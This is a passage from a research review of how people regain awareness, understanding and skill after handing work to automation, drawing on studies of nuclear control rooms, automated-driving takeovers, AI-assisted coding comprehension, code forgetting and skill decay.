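The objection to the awareness measure is harder to answer. After each scenario, crew members rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Ratings collected at the end also miss any confusion that the crew cleared up along the way. Jamieson and Skraaning have defended the method as a practical way to avoid interrupting the crews, and note that nobody has a fully validated measure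 for this kind of work. But the ratings still do not measure whether crews knew the plant's current state, so the reported rise in situation awareness is weak evidence that more automation kept them better informed.

The finding on performance holds up better. The study had only eight crews, and Wickens and colleagues reasonably asked whether it could have detected a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning then added comparable data from two more scenarios and still found no effect on response time or task performance. They estimated that the larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed (a statistical power of 0.94), though it could still have missed a smaller one.

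The crews themselves, however, reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues thought the study gave these reports too little weight, while Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the crews may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system. Either way, people who feel out of touch are likely to spend longer checking before they act, even if they then act correctly.

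Wickens and colleagues also objected that the study did not measure routine performance. Without that measure, it could not show whether the crews' worse recovery came with better routine work. This omission does not invalidate the finding about recovery, however.

Jamieson and Skraaning have made it hard to treat the lumberjack effect as a general law, but they have not shown that professionals are immune to it. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the effect's application to real workplaces an open issue. Du, Niu and colleagues (2019) studied spacecraft docking in *Performance, workload, and situation awareness in manual and automation-aided rendezvous and docking* and concluded that automation can harm several aspects of how highly experienced operators function.

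Nuclear crews also have advantages that an owner returning to a delegated domain lacks. They work in teams, train for faults, and were in the room the whole time. If they coped equally well at every degree of automation, that may be because they had little chance to lose track of the situation.

### Degree of automation and length of absence

All of this research compares how much of the work people hand over, and little of it examines how long they have been away. In the navigation experiment, people under full automation sat at the same task as people who worked by hand and had been away no longer, but they did less of the work. The meta-analysis combined comparisons of this kind, so its correlation of −0.34 describes what happens as the degree of automation rises. It cannot show that resuming oversight gets harder the longer someone has been away.

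Suppose two firms delegate their billing to an agent on the same day. One has an engineer choose among the agent's proposed changes, while the other lets the agent choose and act alone. If both firms' engineers take billing back after three months, the laboratory evidence gives some reason to expect the second engineer to have more trouble. But it doesn't indicate whether either would have more trouble after three months than after one, or whether the gap between them would widen, close or stay the same.

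The dissertation *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* is a partial exception because it varied how long the person and the computer each held control within a session. Experiments on automated driving are another, since they vary the time before a driver must take over, though usually by minutes. Both timescales are far shorter than the months over which people may lose the ability to do the work at all.

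The laboratory results are also an imperfect guide to delegation because the participants were supposed to be watching, and the researchers measured how much they failed to take in. Someone who has delegated a domain may not be watching at all. They may therefore lose almost all knowledge of the latest events within a short absence, and a longer absence may add little to the loss. The billing engineer will not know about last night's failed payments whether she left a week ago or a year ago, and in either case she can read the list in a few minutes.

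However, she will understand those events much less well from the same list of sixty payments if the agent has meanwhile replaced both the payment provider and the rule on suspending accounts. The second and third levels of situation awareness depend on knowing how the system works. If they take more effort to regain after a long absence, that is probably largely because the system has changed in ways she has not followed.

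## Time away from control in automated driving

Driving researchers can vary time away directly, by choosing how long a car drives itself before it asks the person to take over. Most of them study conditional automation, which the industry calls Level 3. The car does all the driving on certain roads, and the person may read or watch a film but must take over when the car asks. United Nations rules already allow such systems on motorways. Some carmakers have nevertheless paused theirs because of weak demand, expensive hardware and the narrow conditions in which the systems work, according to Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*

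### Why hands return before understanding

Three periods start when the car issues a takeover request. Takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate control input, usually turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. The time to regain awareness ends when the driver knows what the surrounding traffic is doing. Stabilisation time ends when the driving returns to normal.

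Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, timed several steps of this process. Sixty people aged 20 to 76 drove a simulator, and some read newspaper articles or played Tetris on a tablet until the car asked them to take over. The table gives the time by which nine in ten of the highly distracted drivers had completed each step.

| Step | Time after the request |
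|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 seconds |
| Had hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 seconds |
| Looked at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 seconds |

Many drivers were therefore probably in control of the car for several seconds before they checked their speed or what was behind them. People who had been driving by hand also took time to make these checks after the same warning, so automation and distraction account for only part of the delay, at most about five seconds of it. A glance at a mirror is only a rough sign of awareness, since a driver can look without taking much in.

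A similar lag appears in real traffic. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022) describes an experiment in which 30 Volvo employees rode on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself while a person in the back seat secretly steered. After four to six minutes, a message gave them six seconds to switch off the automation. One second after it appeared, only 8% of their gaze was on the road, because they had looked towards the message on the instrument panel. Their attention to the road took about 15 seconds to return to its level in ordinary driving.

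Drivers can return their hands to the wheel before they understand the traffic, because the movement doesn't depend on what other cars are doing. Understanding the traffic takes several observations. For example, a driver cannot tell from a single glance whether the car behind is catching up. In an experiment described in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, people watching videos of a three-lane road needed between 7 and 20 seconds to be able to reproduce the layout of the traffic, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' speeds relative to their own.

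Steering well also takes longer than starting to steer. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined data from two simulator experiments and found that speed and weaving settled within eight to ten seconds, while heart rate and skin conductance, both signs of stress, took longer. Other estimates they review vary widely. Drivers who had to say aloud when they felt stable took 11.5 to 28.7 seconds on average, depending on the experiment. In another study, about a quarter of drivers were still straying from their lane more than five minutes after taking over.

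### What an average takeover time leaves out

The usual summary of this research is a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases in the literature. Liang, Calvert and van Lint cite this mean and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (June 2026), a review of 100 articles. They calculated a mean of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported.

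The 2.72 seconds come from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues. Each of the 520 cases is the average for a group of people in one experimental condition, so individual drivers varied more than the range suggests. Most drivers respond quickly and a minority take far longer, so a warning that suits the average driver will be too short for many others.

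Takeover time also depends on how much time people think they have. The slowest group in the meta-analysis had a 60-second countdown and took nearly 20 seconds, but they may not have needed that long. Within experiments, a longer warning increased the mean takeover time by 1.35 seconds, about as much as holding a phone or other device did. Takeover time therefore partly reflects how quickly drivers choose to respond, as well as how quickly they can.

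Liang and colleagues want cars to adjust the warning to the driver and the situation. The car would first predict the takeover time and then add a buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the point where the automation can no longer cope, such as when it reaches a blocked lane. Most studies that recommend a specific budget suggest 5 to 15 seconds. From these studies, Liang and colleagues calculated a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a mean buffer of 6.00 seconds. The buffer is longer because it has to cover prediction errors and leave the driver time to understand the scene and act without panic.

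They also expect a limit to the benefit, since drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. In their proposed curve, outcomes improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly decline. They based the curve on a qualitative reading of the literature and have not yet fitted it to data.

### An hour compared with ten minutes

Zhang and colleagues could not determine how the length of the automated drive affects takeover time, because many of the studies did not record that length. A few researchers have varied it on purpose. In *Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance* (Bourrelly, Jacobé de Naurois and colleagues, 2019), 30 people watched a film of their choice in a simulator while the car drove for ten minutes, then an hour, then ten minutes again. Each stretch ended with a takeover request. After the hour, drivers reacted more slowly, swerved more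 sharply and were drowsier than after a short stretch. Portron, Perrotte and colleagues (2024) put the difference in takeover time at half a second in *Getting back in the loop*.

Everyone completed the three stretches in the same order, which makes the effect of the hour hard to isolate. Drivers had practised one takeover before the long stretch ended and two before the last short one did. This practice matters because Zhang and colleagues found that a second takeover was about one second faster than the first, twice the effect that Bourrelly and colleagues were measuring. Practice may therefore have made the hour seem less harmful than it was when compared with the first ten minutes, and more harmful when compared with the last ten. Starting half of the drivers with the hour would have helped to separate its effect from that of practice.

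Bourrelly and colleagues recommend several short periods of automation instead of one long one. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not compare an unbroken hour with an hour split into short stretches.

### Four durations in one simulator

Portron and colleagues tested whether performance worsens steadily with time. They put 51 students into groups that rode for 5, 15, 45 or 60 minutes, matching the groups for age, sex, sleepiness and annual mileage rather than assigning students at random. The students watched the film *Aquaman* on a screen beside the steering wheel. When the takeover request came, the car ahead began braking from 113 to 33 km/h, and a student who did nothing would hit it after 8.3 seconds. The researchers had switched off automatic emergency braking to see what the drivers themselves did. After a ten-minute break, each student repeated the drive and resumed the film.

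| Automated drive | Crash rate, first drive | Crash rate, second drive | Mean takeover time, first drive | Mean takeover time, second drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 15% | 15% | 3.21 s | 3.27 s |
| 15 minutes | 0% | 0% | 3.47 s | 3.52 s |
| 45 minutes | 23% | 31% | 4.07 s | 3.67 s |
| 60 minutes | 8% | 15% | 4.51 s | 4.18 s |

The crash rates did not rise steadily with the length of the ride. Some students crashed after only five minutes, and those who rode for an hour crashed less often than those who rode for 45 minutes. Portron and colleagues suggest that it might be sensible to limit automated driving to between 15 and 30 minutes, partly because nobody in the 15-minute group crashed. But each group had only 12 or 13 members, so a single crash changes a group's rate by about eight percentage points. Also, nobody rode for 20 or 30 minutes.

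The film also complicates the comparison, because all the students started it at the beginning and each group was therefore watching a different scene when the request came. The 15-minute group saw fights before both requests. The 45-minute and 60-minute groups saw dialogue before the first request and a fight before the second, and they crashed more often the second time. Fight scenes were thus not consistently associated with crashes, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of a scene from the effect of time.

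Takeover times look more orderly, with the mean in the first drive rising at each step in duration, from 3.21 to 4.51 seconds. But the differences among the four groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.097, above the usual limit of 0.05). Portron and colleagues then pooled the groups to compare students who had ridden for less than 30 minutes with those who had ridden for more. The means were 3.35 and 4.33 seconds, a significant difference (p = 0.019). Because the researchers decided to pool the groups after seeing the trend, the second p-value overstates the strength of the evidence.

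The timings also leave out every drive that ended in a crash. Most of the students who crashed had failed to respond to the request, so the averages exclude some of the worst performances, more of them from the 45-minute group than from any other.

Most of the extra time came after the driver had looked up. The average time to the first glance at the road was a third of a second longer in the 60-minute group than in the 5-minute group, while the time from that glance to taking control was a second longer. Neither increase was significant. A long absence may make the road harder to interpret, but sleepiness could also explain the longer delay after the first glance.

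In the second drive, having seen the braking car once, the students braked less hard and took 7.0 seconds to reach the widest point of their swerve, compared with 11.2 seconds in the first. The gap between the pooled groups shrank to about half a second and was no longer significant. But crashes did not become rarer. The percentages correspond to six crashes in the first drive and eight in the second, and no student crashed twice. Practice seems to have made successful takeovers smoother without helping the students who missed the request.

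### A real car on a test track

People may behave differently in a real car than in a simulator, where a crash can't hurt them. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) took 17 Volvo employees to a test track. Each had one automated stretch of 4.5 minutes and one of 14 minutes, and about half had the longer one first. They played a game on a tablet while a person in the back seat secretly drove. They were asked to take back control at about 60 to 70 km/h. About five to seven seconds later, the car ahead moved aside to reveal traffic cones laid out to imitate road works.

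Nobody crashed. The mean takeover time was 2.91 seconds after the short stretch and 3.53 seconds after the long one. After the long stretch, four drivers had to try twice because they first held down two steering-wheel buttons for less than the required 0.6 seconds. Excluding these four drivers lowers the long-stretch mean to 3.12 seconds, so the failed presses explain about two thirds of the difference. The researchers suspect the drivers had forgotten to hold the buttons, or were so immersed in the game that they clicked them out of habit.

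After taking over, people began steering around the cones at about the same time as in manual driving, or slightly earlier. They drove a little faster and accelerated somewhat harder, but nowhere near the level of an emergency manoeuvre. Pipkorn and colleagues found no credible effect of the length of the automated stretch on how well people drove.

The test-track experiment therefore did not confirm the larger effects found in simulators, but it does not rule them out, because its long stretch lasted only 14 minutes. The simulator experiments that found worse driving compared 10 minutes with an hour, or 25 minutes with 50. Another simulator experiment compared 5 minutes with 20 and, like the test-track experiment, found no such effect. An effect that appears only after half an hour or more would fit all of these results.

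The timing of the hazard probably mattered too. In many simulator experiments, the takeover request and the obstacle appear together, so drivers have to find the pedals and respond to the danger at the same time. On the test track, most drivers had their hands on the wheel and the automation off before they saw any cones. Simulators may also exaggerate delays. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a comparison in which the mean takeover time was 1.4 seconds longer in a simulator than on a road.

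### Sleepiness and lost awareness

A driver who has watched a film for an hour may take back control badly because she is sleepy or because she does not know what the traffic is doing. Drowsiness dulls the senses and slows movement, but a driver who is wide awake can know just as little about the traffic. Coffee might help a sleepy driver, but one who is alert and has lost track of the traffic needs time to look around.

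Portron and colleagues rated the students' drowsiness from video for each minute of the drive. Drowsiness increased with time, but the crash rate did not. Only two of the students who crashed were extremely drowsy, and one of them had ridden for just five minutes. The others who crashed were so absorbed in the film that they did not respond to the request to take over.

At 113 km/h, the positions of nearby cars can change completely within a few minutes, so a student may know as little about them after five minutes of film as after an hour. If so, lost awareness would affect all four groups about equally, and any difference between short and long drives would more likely come from sleepiness or deeper absorption in the film. Gruden and colleagues also consider fatigue a more likely cause of the harm that Bourrelly and colleagues found after an hour. This remains unsettled because none of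 the three experiments on duration tested what drivers knew about the traffic when the request came.

### What carries over to AI agents

The finding most likely to hold for AI agents is that people can regain control well before they regain understanding. If a firm measured re-entry by how long a returning engineer took to issue her first command, it would record a quick recovery even if she had no idea which charges were wrong. The firm would learn more by timing how long she took to find planted faults.

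The drivers whose button presses failed had forgotten or fumbled a simple procedure they practised the same day, so an owner who last used an agent's override a year ago could easily do the same. If the time people need to resume oversight varies as much as takeover times do, a firm that plans for the average will give its slower staff too little time.

But an AI agent's mistakes often come without the warning that usually starts a takeover experiment. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, point out that 93% of the takeover times in the 2019 meta-analysis were measured after a request. In an analysis of self-driving test cars in the United States, people initiated three quarters of the nearly 160,000 exits from automated mode. An agent that does not detect its own mistake will not ask anyone to take over, so noticing the mistake may take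 far longer than the takeover itself.

Drivers also withdraw less from the task than owners who have delegated a domain. Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied eight professional driving assessors in real traffic jams, using a car that only appeared to drive itself. The assessors were free to stop watching the road but generally kept monitoring it, at least during short periods of use.

The durations are not comparable either. De Winter and colleagues calculated that driving time in takeover experiments averaged 51 minutes per person, including practice. The first-drive trend that Portron and colleagues found cannot be meaningfully extended to three months. Extending it in a straight line would add about 51 minutes to the takeover time, but part of the trend may come from sleepiness, which would not keep building up while an engineer is away for three months.

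The greatest difference is how much the domain changes while the person is away. A driver can take in the road again in less than half a minute because she needs to know where the other cars are now, and rarely which ones passed during the film. In a billing system, a pricing rule that the agent changed in March still determines the invoices in June, so the engineer has to learn about old changes as well as the present state. Driving experiments don't reproduce her situation, because the pedals and traffic rules stay the same while the driver watches the film.

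## Losing knowledge of how a system works and why

When the billing engineer reads the rule the agent changed in March, she can work out which accounts it affects and what it does to their invoices. But she may not be able to find out from the code why anyone wanted the rule, or which promise to a customer she would break by deleting it. She may have known once and forgotten, or she may never have known, because an agent can build part of a system in an afternoon without her seeing it.

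### Naur's theory of a program

In 1985 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programming mainly produces knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the program text is secondary. He called this knowledge a theory. Someone who has it can relate each part of the program to the real activity it supports, justify why the part is as it is, and see how to fit in a new requirement without spoiling the design. Naur thought that text could not carry all of this, because seeing that a new requirement resembles something the program already does takes judgement that nobody can write down as a complete set of rules.

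His main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can execute. A second team wanted to extend it and had the full code, the documentation and advice from the original team. They still proposed patches that would have ruined the design, even though the documentation discussed the features they should have used. The original team saw the problem at once and found simple alternatives. Later, other programmers extended the compiler without the original team's help, and their additions made the old design useless.

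One compiler is not enough evidence that documentation never works, and Naur wrote long before a program could read a whole codebase and answer questions about it. But in his account, people acquire the theory of a program by building it. If an agent builds it instead, the program's owners may never form a theory, and whatever the agent worked out may be lost when its session ends unless someone saves it.

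### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Margaret-Anne Storey of the University of Victoria in Canada applies Naur's idea to software development with AI. She taught a course in which student teams built software products over a semester. By week eight, one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code. When Storey looked into it with them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together, and nobody had written the reasons down.

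Storey distinguishes three kinds of debt:

- Technical debt consists of shortcuts in the system itself that make later changes more expensive. If the agent has copied the part-month calculation into five files, anyone who corrects it must find all five.
- Cognitive debt is the gap between the understanding a person or team has of a system and the understanding their work requires. The calculation may be in one tidy file, but nobody knows that the rule for suspending accounts depends on it.
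- Intent debt consists of missing written goals, constraints and reasons that people and AI systems need to change a system safely. No document records why forty accounts have special rules.

Each kind of debt can make the others worse. When the reasons for a design aren't written down, people struggle to understand the system. They then design changes badly, which makes the code harder to understand. Storey expects AI to help with technical debt, because it can tidy code and write tests automatically, but she expects cognitive and intent debt to grow, because AI produces code faster than a team can learn it.

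The student team is a single case, and Storey concedes that its code may have been messy too. Her account illustrates how easily people mistake one kind of debt for another, but it can't show how much of the delay each caused.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive debt as a gap in understanding. This gap can widen even if nobody forgets anything, because the agent keeps changing the system. It also depends on the job, since an engineer may know enough to answer a customer's question but far too little to change the tax rules.

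Storey treats cognitive debt as a property of a team, so one person's ignorance does little harm if a colleague knows the answer. Other researchers apply the term to individuals. Kosmyna and colleagues use it in a third sense. They measured the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found the weakest connectivity between brain regions in those who used ChatGPT. That finding concerns mental engagement during a task and is not evidence about how well anyone understands a particular system.

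### Flawless code that nobody understands

Suppose the agent's billing code has no technical debt, is fast and thoroughly tested, and produces correct invoices every time, but no person knows how it works. On an ordinary day this does the firm no harm, and someone might reasonably ask why anyone should understand the code.

Storey acknowledges, as do Tavantzis and colleagues, that people already depend on code they don't understand. Few programmers read the machine instructions that a compiler produces, and many use libraries of ready-made code without studying them. But the programmer can still read the source code that the compiler worked from, and somebody maintains the library. When an agent writes billing code from a short instruction, it has to settle dozens of questions that the instruction left open, and there may be nobody who knows how it settled them.

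Losing this knowledge causes trouble when something outside the code changes. A new tax law may require different invoices, or a customer may claim that the firm promised a lower price. Good code makes the tax change easier to handle, because the engineer can find the relevant part quickly and an AI can explain how it works. The price dispute is harder, because an AI can suggest a plausible reason for the customer's special rule but is only guessing unless a contract or an email supports it. Storey warns that intent may be difficult or even impossible to recover later, and so advises teams to record it when they make a decision.

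Whether code is "flawless" also depends on what people have agreed it should do. Code that applies a 20% discount correctly is wrong if the firm meant to end the discount in April. Without a record of that decision, an owner could run every test and still miss the mistake. Clean code therefore helps an owner learn how a system works much more than it helps them learn why it works that way.

### What practitioners report

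Programmers began describing these problems in blogs before researchers had measured them. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources published between February 2025 and September 2026, of which 58 were articles by practitioners and 11 came from companies or vendors. Many of the writers say that the loss stays hidden while the code works and the tests pass, and that they notice it when they have to change the code or explain it. Some teams then avoid parts of the code they no longer trust.

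According to one article, an incident that would have been "a ten-minute fix" for someone who understood the system became "a four-hour forensic investigation". The second figure is 24 times the first, but nobody timed a comparable repair by someone who knew the system. The incident also may not be typical, because people are more likely to write about difficult repairs than easy ones.

The review collects experiences and opinions, and by design does not measure how common each is. Its sources are also not fully independent. Publication peaked in March 2026, a month after a blog post by Storey popularised the term "cognitive debt", and many of the accounts respond to that post. Storey also co-wrote the review. The team reduced this problem by leaving out sources that merely restated her position, but agreement among the rest is still weaker evidence than agreement among 76 independent sources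 would be. The reports are most useful as a list of claims to test.

### Finding faults in self-written, generated and unseen code

The most direct test so far is an experiment in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026). The analysis covers 35 students, academic staff and professional developers, who each received three small Java programming problems, such as calculating invoices for different types of customer. Each participant solved one problem by hand, solved another with the help of a chat-based language model, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which problem went with which condition. They didn't tell participants that a test of understanding would follow, so that nobody would study the code unusually hard.

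Each solution a participant wrote first had to pass a set of tests. The experimenter then planted four faults in it, for example by turning a plus into a minus or reversing a condition, and asked the participant to find them. Participants also looked for five faults in a ready-made solution, which they had not seen before, to the problem they had only read about.

| Code | Faults found | Average time spent searching | Estimated time per fault found |
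|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
| Generated with the model's help | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

On average, people finished searching for faults 20% faster in self-written code than in generated code and found 11% more of the faults. Oertel and colleagues tested these two differences only in combination, as time per fault found, using a statistical model that adjusted for experience, skill, task and order. On this measure, the advantage of self-written code was barely significant (p = 0.043).

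The advantage was smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.27) in a second analysis, which covered 33 people and left out the unseen code. That analysis also included people's ratings of how well they understood their code, which could hide a real difference because the ratings partly measure the same thing as the fault search. Even so, the evidence that people understand code they wrote better than code they generated is fairly fragile.

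The evidence on unseen code is much firmer. People took about twice as long per fault in unseen code as in code they had generated with a model (p < 0.001), and 2.7 times as long as in code they had written. They evidently learn a good deal from prompting a model, judging its answers and fitting the code together, even if they learn more from writing the code.

The loss also added little time in this experiment. Using the model cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to less than 15, and the search for faults then took only 30 seconds longer. But people also missed more faults, and on a real system a missed fault may do far more harm than a 30-second delay. Each program was a single method, a short named block of code. Three participants who noticed little or no difference at this size expected one in larger programs.

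Participants who kept more of the model's code took significantly longer per fault, as did those who pasted more of the task description into their prompts. Participants also did not obviously spend the time they saved on extra checks. One described their approach to a generated solution as "tests pass, zap, done", and left the rest as "a problem for my future self".

The experiment partly measured memory. Participants said they recognised 59% of the faults they found in self-written code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in generated code. They searched for the faults in the same session in which they had produced the code. After three months away, a program's author would remember fewer of its lines, so the advantage of having written it might well be smaller.

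An engineer who prompts an agent for each change and looks at the output is in roughly the same position as the participants searching generated code. Once she hands over the whole domain, everything the agent adds is unseen code to her. The experiment therefore suggests that people lose some understanding when they stop writing the code themselves, but lose the most when they stop taking part in the changes.

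### What people learn from directing an agent

Participants in that experiment used a chat window and copied the code across themselves. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent, which edits a person's files directly. In the study, 54 computer science students built a browser game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half used the agent. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they wrote or adapted nearly all the code themselves.

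The students then answered twelve questions about their own programs from memory, except where a question showed them a piece of the code. For example, they had to recognise which functions their program contained and say what would happen if someone changed a given line. Students who had used the agent had finished the game faster and met more of its requirements, but their average score on these questions was more than 0.8 standard deviations below the other group's, which researchers conventionally call a large effect.

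In the last part, all the students extended their own game using only the chatbot, adding another way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. This is a small version of taking work back from an agent. The agent users did slightly better than the others because they started from better programs. When Balepur and colleagues allowed for the quality of the first version, the agent users did worse. Good code can thus make up for some missing understanding, at least when the change is small and the person made the program an hour earlier.

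Students who reviewed the agent's changes still scored lower on average than those who used the chatbot. The seven who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through automatically by typing the next prompt. The reviewers had also scored higher on a quiz before the experiment, so their better understanding may have come partly from better preparation. One agent user said, "I didn't have to think at all." The agent users knew they understood less, but still preferred the agent.

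Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss when people learned something new. They gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant for explanations or complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The group with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.010) and had not completed the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to resolve them on their own, which is probably how they learned to recognise them.

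Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. Four people who only had it write the code averaged 39% on the quiz, while two others who followed up with questions about the code averaged 86%. The groups were small and people chose how they worked, so this is only weak evidence that the questions caused the difference. It fits the other experiments, in which people who did more of the thinking understood more.

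The quiz tested knowledge of a library that programmers can use in many systems, so the result bears on general skill as well as knowledge of one program. However, Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 21 people in which Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension between those who had AI and those who didn't, although participants who let the AI steer them struggled. The two larger experiments used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which are old by the standards of late 2026. People probably learn less about the code when they use a better agent, because they make fewer corrections.

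### Newcomers to AI-assisted code

A larger experiment seems at first to contradict this. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested 151 people, 95% of them professional developers, in two stages. In the first, 76 people added a feature to a recipe-finding web application, about half of them with an AI assistant. In the second, 75 new participants were each randomly assigned one of the resulting programs, written with or without AI, and had to add another feature without using AI.

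The newcomers took a median of 136 minutes to extend the AI-assisted programs and 173 minutes to extend the others. The difference was not significant (p = 0.56), with plausible values ranging from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted programs. Borg and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of the finished code either.

Both results can be true because the experiments measured different things. Oertel and colleagues, like Balepur and colleagues, tested what people know about a program they have just made. Borg and colleagues tested what a newcomer can learn from the program itself. An author who lets an AI write a clear program may know little about it, even though a newcomer can read it as easily as any other clear program. The newcomers in both groups started without any theory of the program, in Naur's sense, so comparing them cannot measure the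 effect of losing that theory.

A returning engineer is in much the same position as those newcomers when she works on parts of the domain that the agent built during the delegation. Borg and colleagues' result is some reassurance that AI-assisted code need not be harder to pick up than code by an unknown colleague. But she would not be a newcomer if she had stayed involved, and Oertel and colleagues' comparison with unseen code gives a rough idea of the advantage she has lost.

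This reassurance is limited because the second stage, though large enough to detect a big difference reliably, had only about a 57% chance of detecting a medium one and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The data also date from late 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. Borg and colleagues saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent, and those who used AI mostly worked with it on a single feature. By contrast, an agent that runs a codebase for months makes hundreds of changes on top of its own earlier ones.

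The amount of code may matter more than its style, because an engineer who returns to five times as many lines has far more to read, even if each line is as readable as before. Four of the people who used AI in the first stage added more than 2,000 lines each, and one of them added 10,788, although much of that was comments, tests and a large library. The most anyone added without AI was 660 lines. Borg and colleagues also cite a study by He and colleagues of 806 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, which found that projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, developed faster but their code became substantially more complex.

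### How developers forget their own code

The engineer once understood the parts of the system that the agent leaves alone, but can forget them. *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, by Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues, surveyed 60 open-source developers to find out how quickly this knowledge fades. Each developer named a file they had worked on and, without looking at it, rated how well they still knew it, from 1 (barely knowing its purpose) to 9 (knowing its purpose, use and structure). The dates of each developer's edits came from the project's records.

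They compared the ratings with a forgetting curve that goes back to the 19th-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus:

R = e^(−t/s)

In the formula R = e^(−t/s), R is the share of the original knowledge that remains, t is the number of days since the person last worked on the material, and s is the strength of the memory, with a larger s meaning slower forgetting. The median strength was 65 among the 27 developers who had edited their file on only one day. At that strength, the formula gives a loss of half the knowledge after about 45 days (65 × ln 2) and about three quarters after three months.

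These numbers are people's own estimates of how well they knew a file, and nobody tested them. Krüger and colleagues excluded anyone who had last edited the file more than a year earlier, so the data don't show whether these estimates keep falling towards zero or level off after longer absences.

The curve fitted poorly for people who had edited a file on several days, who often rated their knowledge highly even months later. Familiarity correlated fairly strongly with the number of days on which a developer had edited the file (a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match) and moderately with the share of the file the developer had written (0.55). An engineer who worked on the billing code for years before handing it over should therefore forget it much more slowly than the 45-day figure implies, but she should quickly forget a part she studied only once, during a brief return.

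Developers who said they closely tracked other people's changes to their files rated their own familiarity with those files no higher than developers who didn't (a correlation of 0.04). Krüger and colleagues were surprised by this, and suggest that some of these developers only read notifications without studying the changes. If so, an owner who skims the agent's list of changes every Monday may stay less familiar with the system than she expects.

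People remember some kinds of system knowledge better than others. For *What Developers (Care to) Recall*, Krüger and Hebig interviewed 17 experienced developers about their own, mostly small, systems and checked the answers against the code. The developers considered a system's architecture and the purpose of its code the most important things to remember, and how accurately they recalled something was related to how important they thought it was. This is moderately good news for an engineer resuming oversight, because forgotten code details are the easiest thing to look up again. But if an agent has restructured the system, the engineer's memory of the architecture will be wrong, and the engineer may trust it because it is vivid.

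The developers rated their own knowledge at the start of the interview and again after each group of questions, and the ratings fell as they thought about their systems. An engineer may therefore underestimate how long she will need to catch up if she makes the estimate before trying to answer questions about the system.

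## Losing the skill to do or judge the work

People can lose their general skill while keeping their knowledge of one system, so an engineer who remembers a billing system well may still have become slow at finding faults in it. The firm's founder, who wrote the first version of the code and has managed staff ever since, may remember exactly why certain customers pay unusual prices but be unable to follow a payment through the program. Good records would greatly help a newcomer who has the skill but doesn't know the system. They would help the founder much less, because the founder needs practice.

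A person's general ability to reason about faults fades mainly from disuse, however much the agent rewrites the system. An engineer who delegates a system to an agent for two years will probably keep most of that ability if they spend the time debugging another product, but probably won't if they move into sales.

### How much skill people lose without practice

In 1998 Winfred Arthur and three colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis of skill decay, the loss of a trained ability through lack of use. They combined 189 results from 53 articles on people tested before and after a period without practice. According to the summary in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), people tested within a day had lost almost nothing (0.01 standard deviations), while those tested after a year or more had lost 1.40. A loss of 1.40 standard deviations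 would move someone from the average score at the end of training to about the 8th percentile of those scores.

The loss did not grow steadily between these two points. In Tatel's breakdown of the results, which gives slightly different figures, the average loss was already about one standard deviation after one to seven days, but only 0.65 after one to three months. Skill is unlikely to return without practice, so the smaller loss at the longer interval is probably because studies with different intervals also tested different tasks. About half of the results came from intervals of a week or less and only 2% from intervals of more than a year, so there is least evidence about the long absences that matter most in delegation.

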